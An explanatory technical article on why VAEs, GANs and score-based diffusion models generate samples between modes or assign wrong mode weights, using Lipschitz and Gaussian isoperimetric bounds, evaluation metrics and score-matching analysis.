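# Mode interpolation and mode imbalance in deep generative models: why VAEs, GANs and score-based models struggle with multimodal distributions

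## Modes, their weights, and three ways to generate data

A deep generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples of data, such as images or sounds. Training starts from a finite set of real examples drawn from an unknown probability distribution. The network defines its own distribution, and training adjusts the network until the two are close. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way for every family of model, including variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and score-based models, usually called diffusion models.

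Many distributions are multimodal, meaning their probability is concentrated in several regions with very little in between. For example, a dataset of handwritten 3s and 7s contains few shapes halfway between the two digits. VAEs, GANs and score-based models all have trouble with such data. Some models generate the halfway shapes, and others generate good 3s and 7s in the wrong proportions.

### Two bells on a line

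The simplest distribution with this structure lives on a line:

ν = ½ N(−m, 1) + ½ N(+m, 1)

A draw from ν is a coin toss that picks a centre, −m or +m, followed by a draw from the Gaussian (bell curve) with that centre and variance 1. ν makes a good running example because almost everything about it has a formula. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a score-based model on 50,000 such draws in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022). The density has two peaks when m is greater than 1 and one peak otherwise. At m = 10 the peaks are twenty standard deviations apart, and only about three draws in ten million land between −5 and 5.

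A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates probability, separated from other such regions by low-probability space. Its weight is its share of the total probability. *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) defines weights exactly by dividing the whole space into regions, one around each peak, and taking the probability of each region. For ν, the natural cut is at zero, which gives each mode a weight of ½.

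Mode interpolation means generating samples in the near-empty space between modes. In a histogram of generated values, it appears as a low band of bars joining the two bells. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) define it formally in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They fix a tiny threshold ε and say that a model interpolates when it generates a point θx + (1 − θ)y, on the straight line between two points x and y of ordinary density, where the data density is below ε. They need the threshold because a Gaussian's density never reaches zero.

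Mode imbalance can occur without any samples in the gap between modes. The histogram then has two well-shaped bells in the right places, but one holds, say, 80% of the samples. In mode collapse, the model loses a mode or most of the variety within it, so a bell is missing or the bells have shrunk to a few spikes. At m = 10, the VAE of Salmona and colleagues produced two recognisable bells with a substantial band of samples between them. Their GAN kept the gap clear but lost parts of the bells, and their score-based model avoided both problems.

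### One pass through a network: VAEs and GANs

VAEs and GANs both generate data by drawing a latent variable z, usually a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and passing it once through a deterministic network. Salmona and colleagues call these push-forward models because the network transforms the distribution of z into a distribution over the data space. VAEs and GANs differ in how they train that network.

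A VAE trains a pair of networks. The encoder takes a data point x and returns a distribution q(z|x) over the latent values that might have produced it. The decoder takes a latent value z and returns a distribution p(x|z) over data points, usually a Gaussian whose centre is the decoder's output f(z). The natural goal is to maximise the likelihood, which is the density that the decoder, fed with Gaussian z, gives to the training data. Computing it would take an integral over every possible z, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

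log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term rises when the decoder reconstructs x well from its code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes codes that stray from the standard Gaussian p(z). Generating a sample requires only the decoder, which computes f(z) from a z drawn from p(z). Some users also add the decoder's Gaussian noise, which merely blurs the output.

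Likelihood penalizes a model far more for missing part of the data than for generating samples where there are no data. As Lai and colleagues point out, the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero density to a place where data occur. If the model instead puts a tenth of its samples in the gap of ν, the density on the bells falls by a tenth and the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.1. Training by likelihood therefore tends to produce models that cover every mode but also generate some samples between modes.

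A GAN has no encoder and no likelihood. Its generator G turns z into a sample G(z), and a second network, the discriminator, estimates which points are real in a mix of real and generated ones. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and shifting the generator so that its samples score as more real. The generator gets a signal only at points it has produced, so a mode it never visits has no direct effect on it. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* that the inventors of GANs already saw the output shrink to a few modes when they trained the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

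The difficulty with ν is visible in a graph of G(z) against a single latent number z. A good generator maps the left part of the latent bell curve to values around −m and the right part to values around +m, so its graph has two gently sloping stretches joined by a steep ramp. The position of the ramp sets the mode weights. With the ramp at z = 0, each mode gets half the samples; at z = 0.52, the left mode gets 70%. The width of the ramp sets the amount of interpolation, because every z on the ramp maps to a point in the gap between the modes.

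The Lipschitz constant L measures how steep such a graph can get. It is the smallest number for which |G(z) − G(z′)| ≤ L|z − z′| holds for every pair of inputs, so the network never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. A network with finite L cannot jump, so its ramp has some width. Salmona et al. and Tanielian et al. both use this fact to derive lower bounds on the spill.

### Many passes: score-based models

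A score-based model starts from a process that destroys data. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe several versions. The one behind the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) is variance-preserving: it shrinks the data slightly at each step while adding Gaussian noise. After t steps a data point x₀ has become

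x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε a standard Gaussian draw

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 at a pace that the noise schedule fixes. The running example behaves very neatly under this process. At every step it is still a pair of unit-variance bells of equal weight, now with centres at ±μ_t, where μ_t = √ᾱ_t · m. Noise simply slides the bells together. For m = 10 they merge into one hump when ᾱ_t drops to 0.01.

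The model learns the score at each noise level. The score is the gradient of the log-density, an arrow pointing towards higher probability. For the noisy version of ν it is

s_t(x) = −x + μ_t · tanh(μ_t x)

Here tanh rises from −1 to 1 around zero. Well to the right of zero, the score is close to μ_t − x, a pull towards the right-hand centre, and the left side mirrors it. At low noise and m = 10, nearly all of the switch between the two pulls happens within 0.2 of zero, where training data rarely fall.

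The network can be trained without a formula for the true score. Training adds noise to a real example, gives the network the noisy example and the noise level, and penalises the squared error of its noise prediction. Dividing that prediction by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives its estimate of the score. Song and colleagues show that, with enough data and capacity, the best possible network equals the true score of the noisy data at every level. Training therefore minimises the Fisher divergence, which Lai and colleagues define as the average squared difference between two distributions' scores. This average is taken where data lie, and for well-separated modes the scores there barely depend on the modes' weights.

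A score network needs a sampler to generate data, and the same network can be used with several samplers. The oldest is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little random noise. Using only the clean data's score, it almost never crosses a wide gap between modes. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced an annealed version, which takes many such steps using the score for heavily noised data, then repeats this at progressively lower noise levels. Song and Ermon tested both samplers with exact scores on a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane with weights 1/5 and 4/5. Only the annealed version recovered the relative weights.

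DDPM's own sampler, the stochastic reverse process, takes one step per noise level:

x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t · s_t(x_t)) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

where β_t is the variance of the noise that the forward process added at step t and z is a fresh Gaussian draw. The deterministic reverse process halves the push from the score and leaves out the fresh noise; DDIM is a widely used sampler of this kind. Song and colleagues prove that, with exact scores and vanishingly small steps, the two processes have the same distribution at every noise level.

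Individual paths still differ greatly. In the running example, the deterministic process moves x away from zero at a speed proportional to μ_t · tanh(μ_t x), so every path that starts at a positive x ends in the right-hand mode. With fresh noise, a path can cross zero repeatedly while the bell curves overlap, and it settles into one mode only later.

Both reverse processes call the network hundreds or thousands of times to generate one sample. The whole chain is still a function of Gaussian noise, so Salmona and colleagues class score-based models as indirect push-forward models. But training fits the score, not the whole chain, and many mild steps can add up to a very steep map.

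### Measuring the two failures

A histogram shows the whole distribution of one-dimensional data. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, Salmona and colleagues projected each generated image onto the line through the two mode centres and drew a histogram of the projections. An image that resembles neither digit may still project onto the middle of a peak, so they also ran a digit classifier and coloured the bars by predicted class.

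We can measure interpolation by the share of samples that fall in the gap between modes. For the running example, Salmona and colleagues count the samples between −m/2 and m/2 and compare their share with the true probability of that interval. A small share takes many samples to measure, so Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million from each model to see the band between modes clearly.

Weights are easier to estimate. One method assigns each sample to a mode, by the nearest peak or with a classifier, and counts the samples in each. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) does this with 4,096 samples per run, enough to estimate a 50% weight to within about one percentage point. Another method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and uses the fitted proportions as the weights. Both methods force stray samples into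 some mode, so a weight is not very informative without the gap share.

Grenioux and colleagues criticize tests of samplers for seldom including mode weights, although these take almost no computation. They study samplers that work from a known density formula, but the criticism also applies to trained models. They also warn against trusting agreement between runs, because a sampler stuck in one mode gives the same wrong weight every time, with zero variance.

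Total variation distance measures both failures at once. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, and it ranges from 0 to 1. But computing it requires densities or a faithful way of sorting samples into bins.

For photographs, researchers mostly use other scores. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off curve between two measures. Precision is how much of the generated distribution a part of the data distribution could have produced, and recall is how much of the data distribution a part of the generated distribution could have produced. The maximum precision on the curve is the share of generated samples inside the data's support, and the maximum recall is the share of data inside the model's support.

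The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets of images through a pre-trained image classifier and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features. When the data are single numbers, it reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The table applies each measure to a faulty copy of ν at m = 10 and counts everything within four standard deviations of a centre as support.

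| Faulty copy of ν | Share in gap | Weight of right mode | Total variation | Precision | Recall | FID on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 10% of samples spread over the gap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Left mode missing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 182 |

Precision and recall are perfect in the first row because they measure only whether a place is reachable, and the usual estimator has the same limitation. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) draw a sphere around each sample, wide enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour, and treat the union of the spheres as the support. The spheres are larger where samples are sparse, so a mode that receives 1% of the samples looks almost as well covered as one that receives half. Tanielian and colleagues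 prove that, under regularity conditions, this estimator converges to the extreme values of the curve.

Away from its extremes, the precision-recall curve does depend on the mode weights. Sajjadi and colleagues show that its balanced point, where precision equals recall, is one minus the total variation distance. But Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) observe in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* that most later variants concentrate on the extremes. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested the effect of this in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, using a mixture of ten modes and reducing the weight of nine of them together. The recall metric of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues failed the test, while coverage, which measures how many real points have a generated point close by, responded as it should.

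FID depends on the mode weights, as the 40 in the first row shows, but only through the mean and covariance. A single broad Gaussian with the mean and variance of ν would have an FID of exactly zero, even with 38% of its samples in the gap. Models with different faults can also get similar scores. Sajjadi and colleagues show two GANs with FIDs of 32 and 29 on handwritten digits, where one produces convincing images of only some of the ten digits and the other produces poor images of all ten.

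With more modes, FID, precision and recall can miss even large errors in the weights. Take four equally spaced modes of the same shape on a line, each with weight 25%, and a model that gives them weights of 33%, 1%, 49% and 17%. The mean and variance match exactly, so the FID on the raw values is zero. Every mode still receives samples, so precision and recall are perfect. The total variation distance, however, is 0.32.

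## Proofs that a smooth generator must place samples between modes

With a single latent number, a generator that covers both modes of ν needs a ramp, which must have nonzero width if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Most generators take in a vector of a hundred or more latent numbers. Even then, an old theorem about the Gaussian distribution shows that the network can't put the ramp where few Gaussian draws land and still send half of its draws to each mode.

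### Borders in a Gaussian latent space

Let μ(B) be the probability that a standard Gaussian draw lands in a region B of the latent space. Let B_r be B plus a margin of width r, meaning every point within distance r of B. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, is

μ(B_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(B)) + r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The two sides are equal when B is a half-space, that is, everything on one side of a flat cut. So among all regions that hold half the probability, a half-space has the lightest margin. For r = 0.1 that margin holds about 4% of the draws. Any other region with half the probability, however contorted, has a margin at least as heavy, whether the latent space has one dimension or a thousand.

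Salmona and colleagues carry this over to the data space. Take a generator g with Lipschitz constant L and a region A of the data space, and let B be the set of latent points that g sends into A. A latent point within r/L of B cannot end up farther than r from A, because g stretches no distance by more than L. So everything in the margin of width r/L around B lands within r of A, and the inequality gives

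P(g(z) in A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(g(z) in A)) + r/L)

This is their Theorem 1. Neither the latent dimension nor the data dimension appears in it.

For the running example, let A be everything below zero and suppose that the generator splits its samples evenly, so that P(g(z) in A) = ½. With r = m/2, the theorem puts at least Φ(m/2L) − ½ of the samples between 0 and m/2. The same argument from the other side gives the same share between −m/2 and 0. The interval [−m/2, m/2] therefore receives at least

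2Φ(m/2L) − 1

of all samples. At m = 10 this is 38% for L = 10 and 4% for L = 100, while the data put about three draws in ten million there. A generator whose graph crosses the gap as a straight line of slope L attains this minimum exactly, and the VAEs and GANs that Salmona and colleagues trained came close to it. For large L the minimum is about 4/L, so a slope of 400 still leaves 1% of the samples in the gap. Matching the data's own share would take a slope of about 14 million.

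The theorem also applies when the decoder's Gaussian noise is added to a VAE's output, because the noisy output is a Lipschitz function of a longer Gaussian vector.

### The slope that an exact fit needs

If the margin shrinks to nothing, the theorem becomes a statement about density on a border: L times the model's density there must be at least the Gaussian density at Φ⁻¹(P(A)). Salmona and colleagues apply this to a mixture of two Gaussians with weights λ and 1 − λ, a common standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart. They place the border halfway between the centres and find that a generator can reproduce the mixture exactly only if

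L ≥ σ · exp(d²/8σ² − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2)

When the weights are equal, the second term in the exponent is zero. For ν, where σ = 1 and d = 2m, the requirement is e^(m²/2). This is about 7 at m = 2, about 3,000 at m = 4 and about 5 × 10²¹ at m = 10.

No generator of ν can have a Lipschitz constant below this figure, and the map that sends each quantile of the Gaussian to the same quantile of ν attains it. This map sends the 30th percentile to the 30th percentile, for example, and its slope at zero is exactly e^(m²/2). Salmona and colleagues prove that for any distribution with a density over the whole line, the quantile map has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, however many latent variables other generators use. Whether the same holds for data in more than one dimension is an open problem.

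The figure of e^50 overstates the practical difficulty. An exact fit must reproduce the density at the centre of the gap, which is so low that no dataset could reveal an error there. A generator that is allowed to place 1% of its samples in the gap needs a slope of only 400. The result that gives the share of samples in the gap at a given slope is more useful.

### Wrong weights buy a cleaner gap

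Suppose the data lie on two separate pieces with nothing at all between them. No finite slope can then give an exact fit. For pieces at distance D with weights λ ≥ ½ and 1 − λ, Salmona and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between model and data is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ) + D/2L) − λ

For equal weights and D = L, this comes to 0.19. If there are more than two pieces, the bound applies to every way of sorting them into two groups, and the worst grouping gives the strongest bound.

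The true minimum is higher than this bound. When D = L, a generator that splits its samples evenly between the two pieces can put at most 31% on each, which leaves 38% in the gap and gives a total variation distance of 0.38. Moving the ramp sideways lowers the distance to 0.34, with 50% of the samples on one piece, 16% on the other and 34% in the gap. The isoperimetric inequality shows that no generator with this slope can do better. Salmona and colleagues explain that the bound is loose mainly because it doesn't account for every sample in the gap also being missing from a mode.

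In this example the best generator for balanced data is an unbalanced one. A ramp at the centre of the latent Gaussian catches many draws, and a ramp farther out catches fewer. If a generator gives a share w of its samples to one side of zero, the same argument as before puts at least

Φ(q + m/2L) − Φ(q − m/2L), with q = Φ⁻¹(w)

of them in the gap of ν. The table gives this minimum for m = 10.

| Split of the generator's samples | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
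|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 38% | 4.0% | 0.40% |
| 90% and 10% | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 99% and 1% | 3.2% | 0.27% | 0.03% |

Changing the split between two modes from 50:50 to 99:1 removes more than 90% of the samples between them at every generator slope. Dropping the smaller mode removes practically all of them, since a generator for a single bell-shaped mode has no gap to cross.

The published bounds loosen in the same way when the data are unbalanced. With weights of 99% and 1%, an exact fit needs a slope 15 times smaller than with equal weights, and the total variation bound at D = L falls from 0.19 to 0.008. Leaving out the rare mode also adds little error, because it holds only 1% of the data.

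### Precision with two modes and with many

Tanielian and colleagues start from the same inequality and bound precision, the share of generated samples that land on the data's support. They assume two equally weighted pieces at distance D and a generator that samples both equally often. If its precision is α, the latent points that map to each piece hold α/2 of the probability. The two sets of latent points are at least D/L apart, so each can have a margin of width D/2L without overlapping the other, and together the enlarged sets hold at most all of the probability. It follows that 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2) + D/2L) ≤ 1. A further simplification leads to their theorem:

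α + D/(√(2π)·L) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)²/2) ≤ 1

At D = L this bound limits precision to 64%, and the unsimplified bound limits it to 62%. At D = 2L the limits are 42% and 32%, so the simplification loosens the bound more as the modes move apart.

The margin argument also works for M equally weighted modes that are at least D apart. Each enlarged set can hold at most 1/M of the probability, which gives

α ≤ M · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − D/2L)

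At D = L the limit is 62% for two modes, 37% for ten, 24% for a hundred and 17% for a thousand. As the number of modes grows, each one gets a smaller cell of the latent space, and most of a small cell lies close to its border. Tanielian and colleagues state the result in a form that also includes recall:

α ≤ (1 + x²)/x² · exp(−ε²/2 − εx), with ε = D/2L and x = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(βM))

where β is the recall, which must exceed 1/M. If β stays fixed while M grows, the limit on precision tends to zero. Their proof assumes that the enlarged cells fill the latent space in equal parts, and they expect the bound to be loose, because they knew of no result on the best way to divide a Gaussian space into three or more cells.

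### The best division of the latent space

Milman and Neeman have since solved that geometric problem for many cases, and *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) applies their solution to generators. Every generator divides its latent space into cells, one for each mode, and each cell contains the points whose outputs are nearest to its mode. Samples between modes come from a strip along the borders of these cells, so a good division is one where this strip has little Gaussian probability.

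When the latent space has d dimensions and the data has M modes, with M at most d + 1, the best division into equal cells starts from M points that are all the same distance from one another and assigns each latent point to the nearest of them. This division is called a simplicial cluster, and all its borders are flat and pass through the origin. Two modes split the space into halves, and three modes split it into 120-degree wedges that meet along a common edge.

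Issenhuth and colleagues prove that this layout is nearly optimal for steep generators. Their data lie in M separate balls of equal weight, arranged so that the midpoint between any two centres is closer to those two than to any other. For any chosen tolerance, if L is large enough, some generator with the simplicial layout comes within that tolerance of the best precision an evenly balanced generator can reach. The loss of precision shrinks in proportion to 1/L. It grows with the number of modes, at least as fast as √(log M) and at most about as fast as √(M log M). For a thousand modes, these two expressions differ by a factor of more than thirty.

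Issenhuth and colleagues could not show that the simplicial layout is the only optimal one, and nobody knows the best division when M exceeds d + 1. The theorem's condition on the centres fails when three modes lie almost on a line, and a GAN they trained on such data separated its cells with two parallel cuts instead. Unequal weights again weaken the limit, because the guaranteed loss depends on the smallest weight. With ten modes, reducing that weight from 10% to 1% makes the guaranteed loss seven times smaller.

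Normalising flows are push-forward models with an invertible network, so their likelihood can be computed directly. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) prove a parallel result for them in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. If the supports of the latent distribution and the data differ in their number of pieces or holes, a flow can approach the data distribution only if its bi-Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the map can stretch or squeeze distances, grows without limit. The theorem covers more shapes than the isoperimetric bounds but gives no rate. It also has little bearing on GANs, because they need not be invertible, and a generator that sends two latent points to the same output already has an infinite bi-Lipschitz constant.

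### What keeps trained generators from being steep

All of these bounds leave the same way out, a steeper generator. Their practical force depends on what holds the slope down during training.

GAN designers often limit L on purpose. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value so that no layer stretches distances, which gives the whole network L ≤ 1 with the usual activation functions. The image generators SAGAN and BigGAN use it, while StyleGAN2 instead penalises the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. These constraints make training more stable. But at L = 1 and m = 10, an evenly split generator would have to put all but about six in ten million of its samples in the gap of ν, so a GAN under such a constraint does better by dropping one mode.

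VAEs have a smoothness penalty that nobody wrote into the objective. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derive it for a VAE whose KL term carries a weight β, with β = 1 as the ordinary case. The encoder turns a data point x into a small cloud of codes around a centre h(x), and the decoder has to reproduce x from every code in the cloud. Where the decoder is steep, a small shift in the code produces a large error. Kumar and Poole approximate the decoder's log-likelihood to second order around h(x), solve for the best shape of the cloud and substitute the solution into the objective. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, training then approximately minimises

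½‖x − g(h(x))‖² + (β/2)‖h(x)‖² + (β/2) · log det(I + JᵀJ/β)

where g(z) is the centre of the decoder's output and J is its Jacobian at h(x). The last term grows with the slope. For gentle slopes it reduces to half the sum of the squared entries of J, and *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (2021) likewise reads the decoder term in Kumar and Poole's approximation as a weighted squared penalty on the Jacobian. When they trained on photographs of faces, larger values of β gave blurrier samples.

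It is less certain how much of the VAE's interpolation this penalty explains. The penalty is logarithmic, so for a decoder that is already steep, a tenfold increase in slope adds only about 2.3β for each latent direction. It also acts at the codes of training examples, and few of those codes lie on the ramp. The clouds could plausibly link the penalty to the interpolation. If a cloud overlapped the ramp, the decoder would map some of its codes to the wrong mode, which would greatly increase reconstruction error. Training therefore moves the codes of the two modes apart, but some Gaussian draws still land in the strip between them when the model generates. Kumar and Poole do not analyse this strip, and Salmona and colleagues offer the implicit penalty only as a possible explanation for the spill they saw.

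### Why VAEs interpolate and GANs drop modes

A generator with a limited slope can either cover both modes and place some samples between them, or drop one mode and place none between them. The training objective determines how heavily each choice is penalized. The table compares the two choices for ν at m = 10 with a slope of at most 10. Each entry is the loss relative to a perfect model, in natural-log units.

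| Objective | Both modes, evenly split | Right-hand mode only |
|---|---|---|
| KL(data ‖ model), which likelihood training minimises | less than 1 | about 99 |
| KL(model ‖ data) | at least 5.1 | 0.69 |
| Usual GAN generator objective, with a perfect discriminator | at least 3.7 | 0.26 |

The first row puts a size on the preference of likelihood training, and so of VAEs, for covering every mode.

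KL(model ‖ data) averages over generated samples. Each sample in the gap adds a lot to it because the data density there is so low, while dropping one mode adds only log 2, because the model's density on the other mode doubles. A GAN's objective is close to this KL. The generator is usually trained to maximize the logarithm of the discriminator's estimate that its samples are real. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that with a perfect discriminator, the resulting gradient is that of KL(model ‖ data) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2. Subtracting such a small quantity does not remove the preference for dropping modes, as the last row shows.

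A simpler model behaves the same way. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) shows a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of two, where minimising KL(data ‖ model) stretches the Gaussian over both modes. For ν, this gives the broad bell curve that has a perfect FID.

The choice of divergence is probably only part of the reason GANs lose modes. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) cites a 2018 comparison in which GANs with different objectives reached similar results after enough tuning. Real discriminators are also imperfect. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) recounts a proof by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator of realistic size, with a number of parameters polynomial in the data dimension, cannot in general detect that modes are missing. If the discriminator cannot detect that a mode is missing,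 the generator is not penalized for it, whatever the divergence. Likelihood training avoids this problem because every training example contributes to the average log-likelihood.

### How far the bounds reach

Dimension probably matters even though it doesn't appear in the formulas. Salmona and colleagues point out that the Euclidean distance between two images tends to grow with the number of pixels, so the slope a generator needs probably grows too. L is the steepest slope anywhere in the network, so a generator with a large L can be very steep in one thin strip and gentle everywhere else. No theorem here prevents a large network from learning such a strip. The proofs establish a trade-off between slope and fit, but the evidence that training favors a gentle slope over a good fit is empirical.

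The proofs also apply only to data with separated modes. ν has them by construction, and handwritten digits come fairly close. Salmona and colleagues regard it as an open question whether photographs do. Push-forward models do well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, without any labels, and they suggest that its distribution may have a single mode or poorly separated modes. But the theorem doesn't support that inference, because a generator with a large enough slope would do equally well on separated modes.

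Issenhuth and colleagues offer some evidence that labelled image sets have separate modes. They extracted features with CLIP, a pre-trained image model, grouped the images with K-means clustering and trained a linear classifier to test how well the groups separate. It reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is only weak evidence of empty space between modes, because K-means cuts any cloud of points, even one with a single mode, into cells with flat borders, and a linear classifier can learn those borders whether or not there is empty space around them.

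### Many steps multiply their slopes

The slopes of successive steps in a score-based model multiply. For ν, tanh(μ_t x) ≈ μ_t x near zero, so one small step of the deterministic reverse process multiplies the distance between two neighbouring points there by about 1 + ½β_t μ_t². Since μ_t² = ᾱ_t m², and β_t ᾱ_t is roughly the amount by which ᾱ_t falls at step t, the terms ½β_t μ_t² add up to about m²/2 over the whole schedule. The total stretch is therefore about e^(m²/2). At m = 10 this is e^50, the slope that a perfect fit requires, and 1,000 steps can produce it with an average stretch of only about 5% each.

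The score network used at each step can have a much smaller slope than the whole chain. The slope of the true score at zero is μ_t² − 1, which never exceeds 99 at m = 10. This fits the experiments of Salmona and colleagues, in which the score network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN but still placed fewer samples between the modes. Their theorem still holds, but L is now the slope of the whole chain, and when that slope is e^50, the minimum share of samples between the modes is negligible.

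Multiplication cannot be the whole explanation, because an ordinary network also composes layers. Ten layers that each stretch distances tenfold would reach a slope of 10¹⁰. Some normalising flows depend on this. Cornish and colleagues describe residual flows, which limit the slope of each layer. Their designers stacked 100 to 200 layers to learn even simple two-dimensional densities.

The difference probably lies in training. The objectives of VAEs and GANs act on the finished map from latent space to data, so a steeper transition between modes brings the instability or the smoothness penalty. Score matching does not involve the slope of the whole sampling chain. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this and the fresh noise at each step help explain why score-based models succeed on separated modes, but they do not prove it. A one-step generator distilled from a diffusion model is a single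 network, so the original bound applies to it in full.

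## Proofs about weights: what a score reveals and what it hides

A score-based model can build the steep map that ν requires, but the modes still get the wrong weights if the steep part is in the wrong place. The model has to get that position from the scores. When the modes are far apart, the score of the clean data contains almost no information about it, and nearly all of the information is in the scores of much noisier data.

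### How a weight enters the score

Take a mixture of a left-hand component with density p₀ and a right-hand component with density p₁, and let w be the weight of the right-hand one, so that p = (1 − w)p₀ + w p₁. Differentiating log p gives

s(x) = (1 − r(x)) · s₀(x) + r(x) · s₁(x), with r(x) = w p₁(x) / p(x)

where s₀ and s₁ are the scores of the two components. The blending factor r(x) is the probability that a draw found at x came from the right-hand component. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, build their analysis on this formula. The component scores do not depend on w at all. The weight acts only through r, and r changes noticeably only where the two components have comparable densities. Deep inside the right-hand mode, p₁ exceeds p₀ by so much that r is almost exactly 1 whether w is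 0.5 or 0.8.

For a version of ν whose right-hand mode has weight w, the blend becomes

s(x) = −x + m · tanh(mx + ½ log(w/(1 − w)))

The pull to the right takes over from the pull to the left at x = −log(w/(1 − w))/2m. With equal weights, this switching point is at x = 0. Raising w to 0.8 moves it left by 0.069 when m = 10, and nothing else about the score changes. A training set of a billion billion examples would probably contain no point within 1 of either switching point.

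Adding noise does not change the weights, because it affects samples from both components in the same way. But once variance-preserving noise has moved the centres of ν inward to ±μ, changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the switching point by 0.69/μ. The table shows the effect of this change at four noise levels. The last column is the Fisher divergence between the two versions, averaged over data with equal weights.

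| Centres of the noisy data | Signal left, ᾱ_t | Shift of the switching point | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 (no noise) | 1 | 0.069 | 6 × 10⁻²² |
| ±3 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
| ±1 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| ±0.1 | 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0.004 |

At μ = 1 the bell curves overlap and the switch happens where there is plenty of data, so a network that puts it in the wrong place incurs a higher loss on ordinary training examples. At μ = 0.1 the curves almost coincide and the switch is very gradual. The heavier mode then adds a push of about 0.06 to the right, which is nearly the same everywhere and fades as the noise grows.

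### Blindness and its price

Statisticians knew about this weakness of score matching before diffusion models became popular. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as blind to the relative mass of two separated components. Li Wenliang and Heishiro Kanagawa wrote a paper on this blindness in 2020. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, restate its main example, a pair of Gaussians like ν. As the Gaussians move apart, the Fisher divergence between two mixtures that differ only in their weights tends to zero, whatever the weights are.

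Zhang and colleagues also prove when the Fisher divergence cannot detect errors in the weights at all. If two densities are positive on the same connected region and have the same score throughout it, the logarithm of their ratio has zero gradient and is therefore constant. That constant must be zero because both densities integrate to 1, so the densities are equal. If the region consists of separate pieces, the ratio can be a different constant on each piece. Each constant is the factor by which that piece's weight is wrong, yet the Fisher divergence is zero.

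A mixture of Gaussians has positive density everywhere, so its score determines its weights in principle, but estimating them by score matching can take a lot of data. Dennehy and colleagues summarise a 2023 result by Koehler, Heckett and Risteski, who showed that the efficiency of plain score matching relative to maximum likelihood depends on the log-Sobolev constant of the distribution. This constant also controls how long Langevin dynamics takes to become independent of its starting point, and for Gaussian mixtures it grows exponentially with the separation of the modes. Widely separated modes therefore slow sampling and also increase the amount of data that score matching needs.

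If the centres and variances of ν are known and only the weight has to be estimated, maximum likelihood amounts to counting the examples on each side of zero. By the usual large-sample formula, score matching on the clean data needs about m/(2πφ(m)) times as many examples for the same accuracy, where φ(m) is the standard Gaussian density at m. This factor is about 5,000 at m = 4 and about 2 × 10²² at m = 10.

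The problem also occurs with discrete data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) applies a discrete version of the Fisher divergence to a mixture of two Poisson distributions. The divergence is almost the same for every candidate weight when the two distributions are well separated, but has its minimum at the true weight when they overlap.

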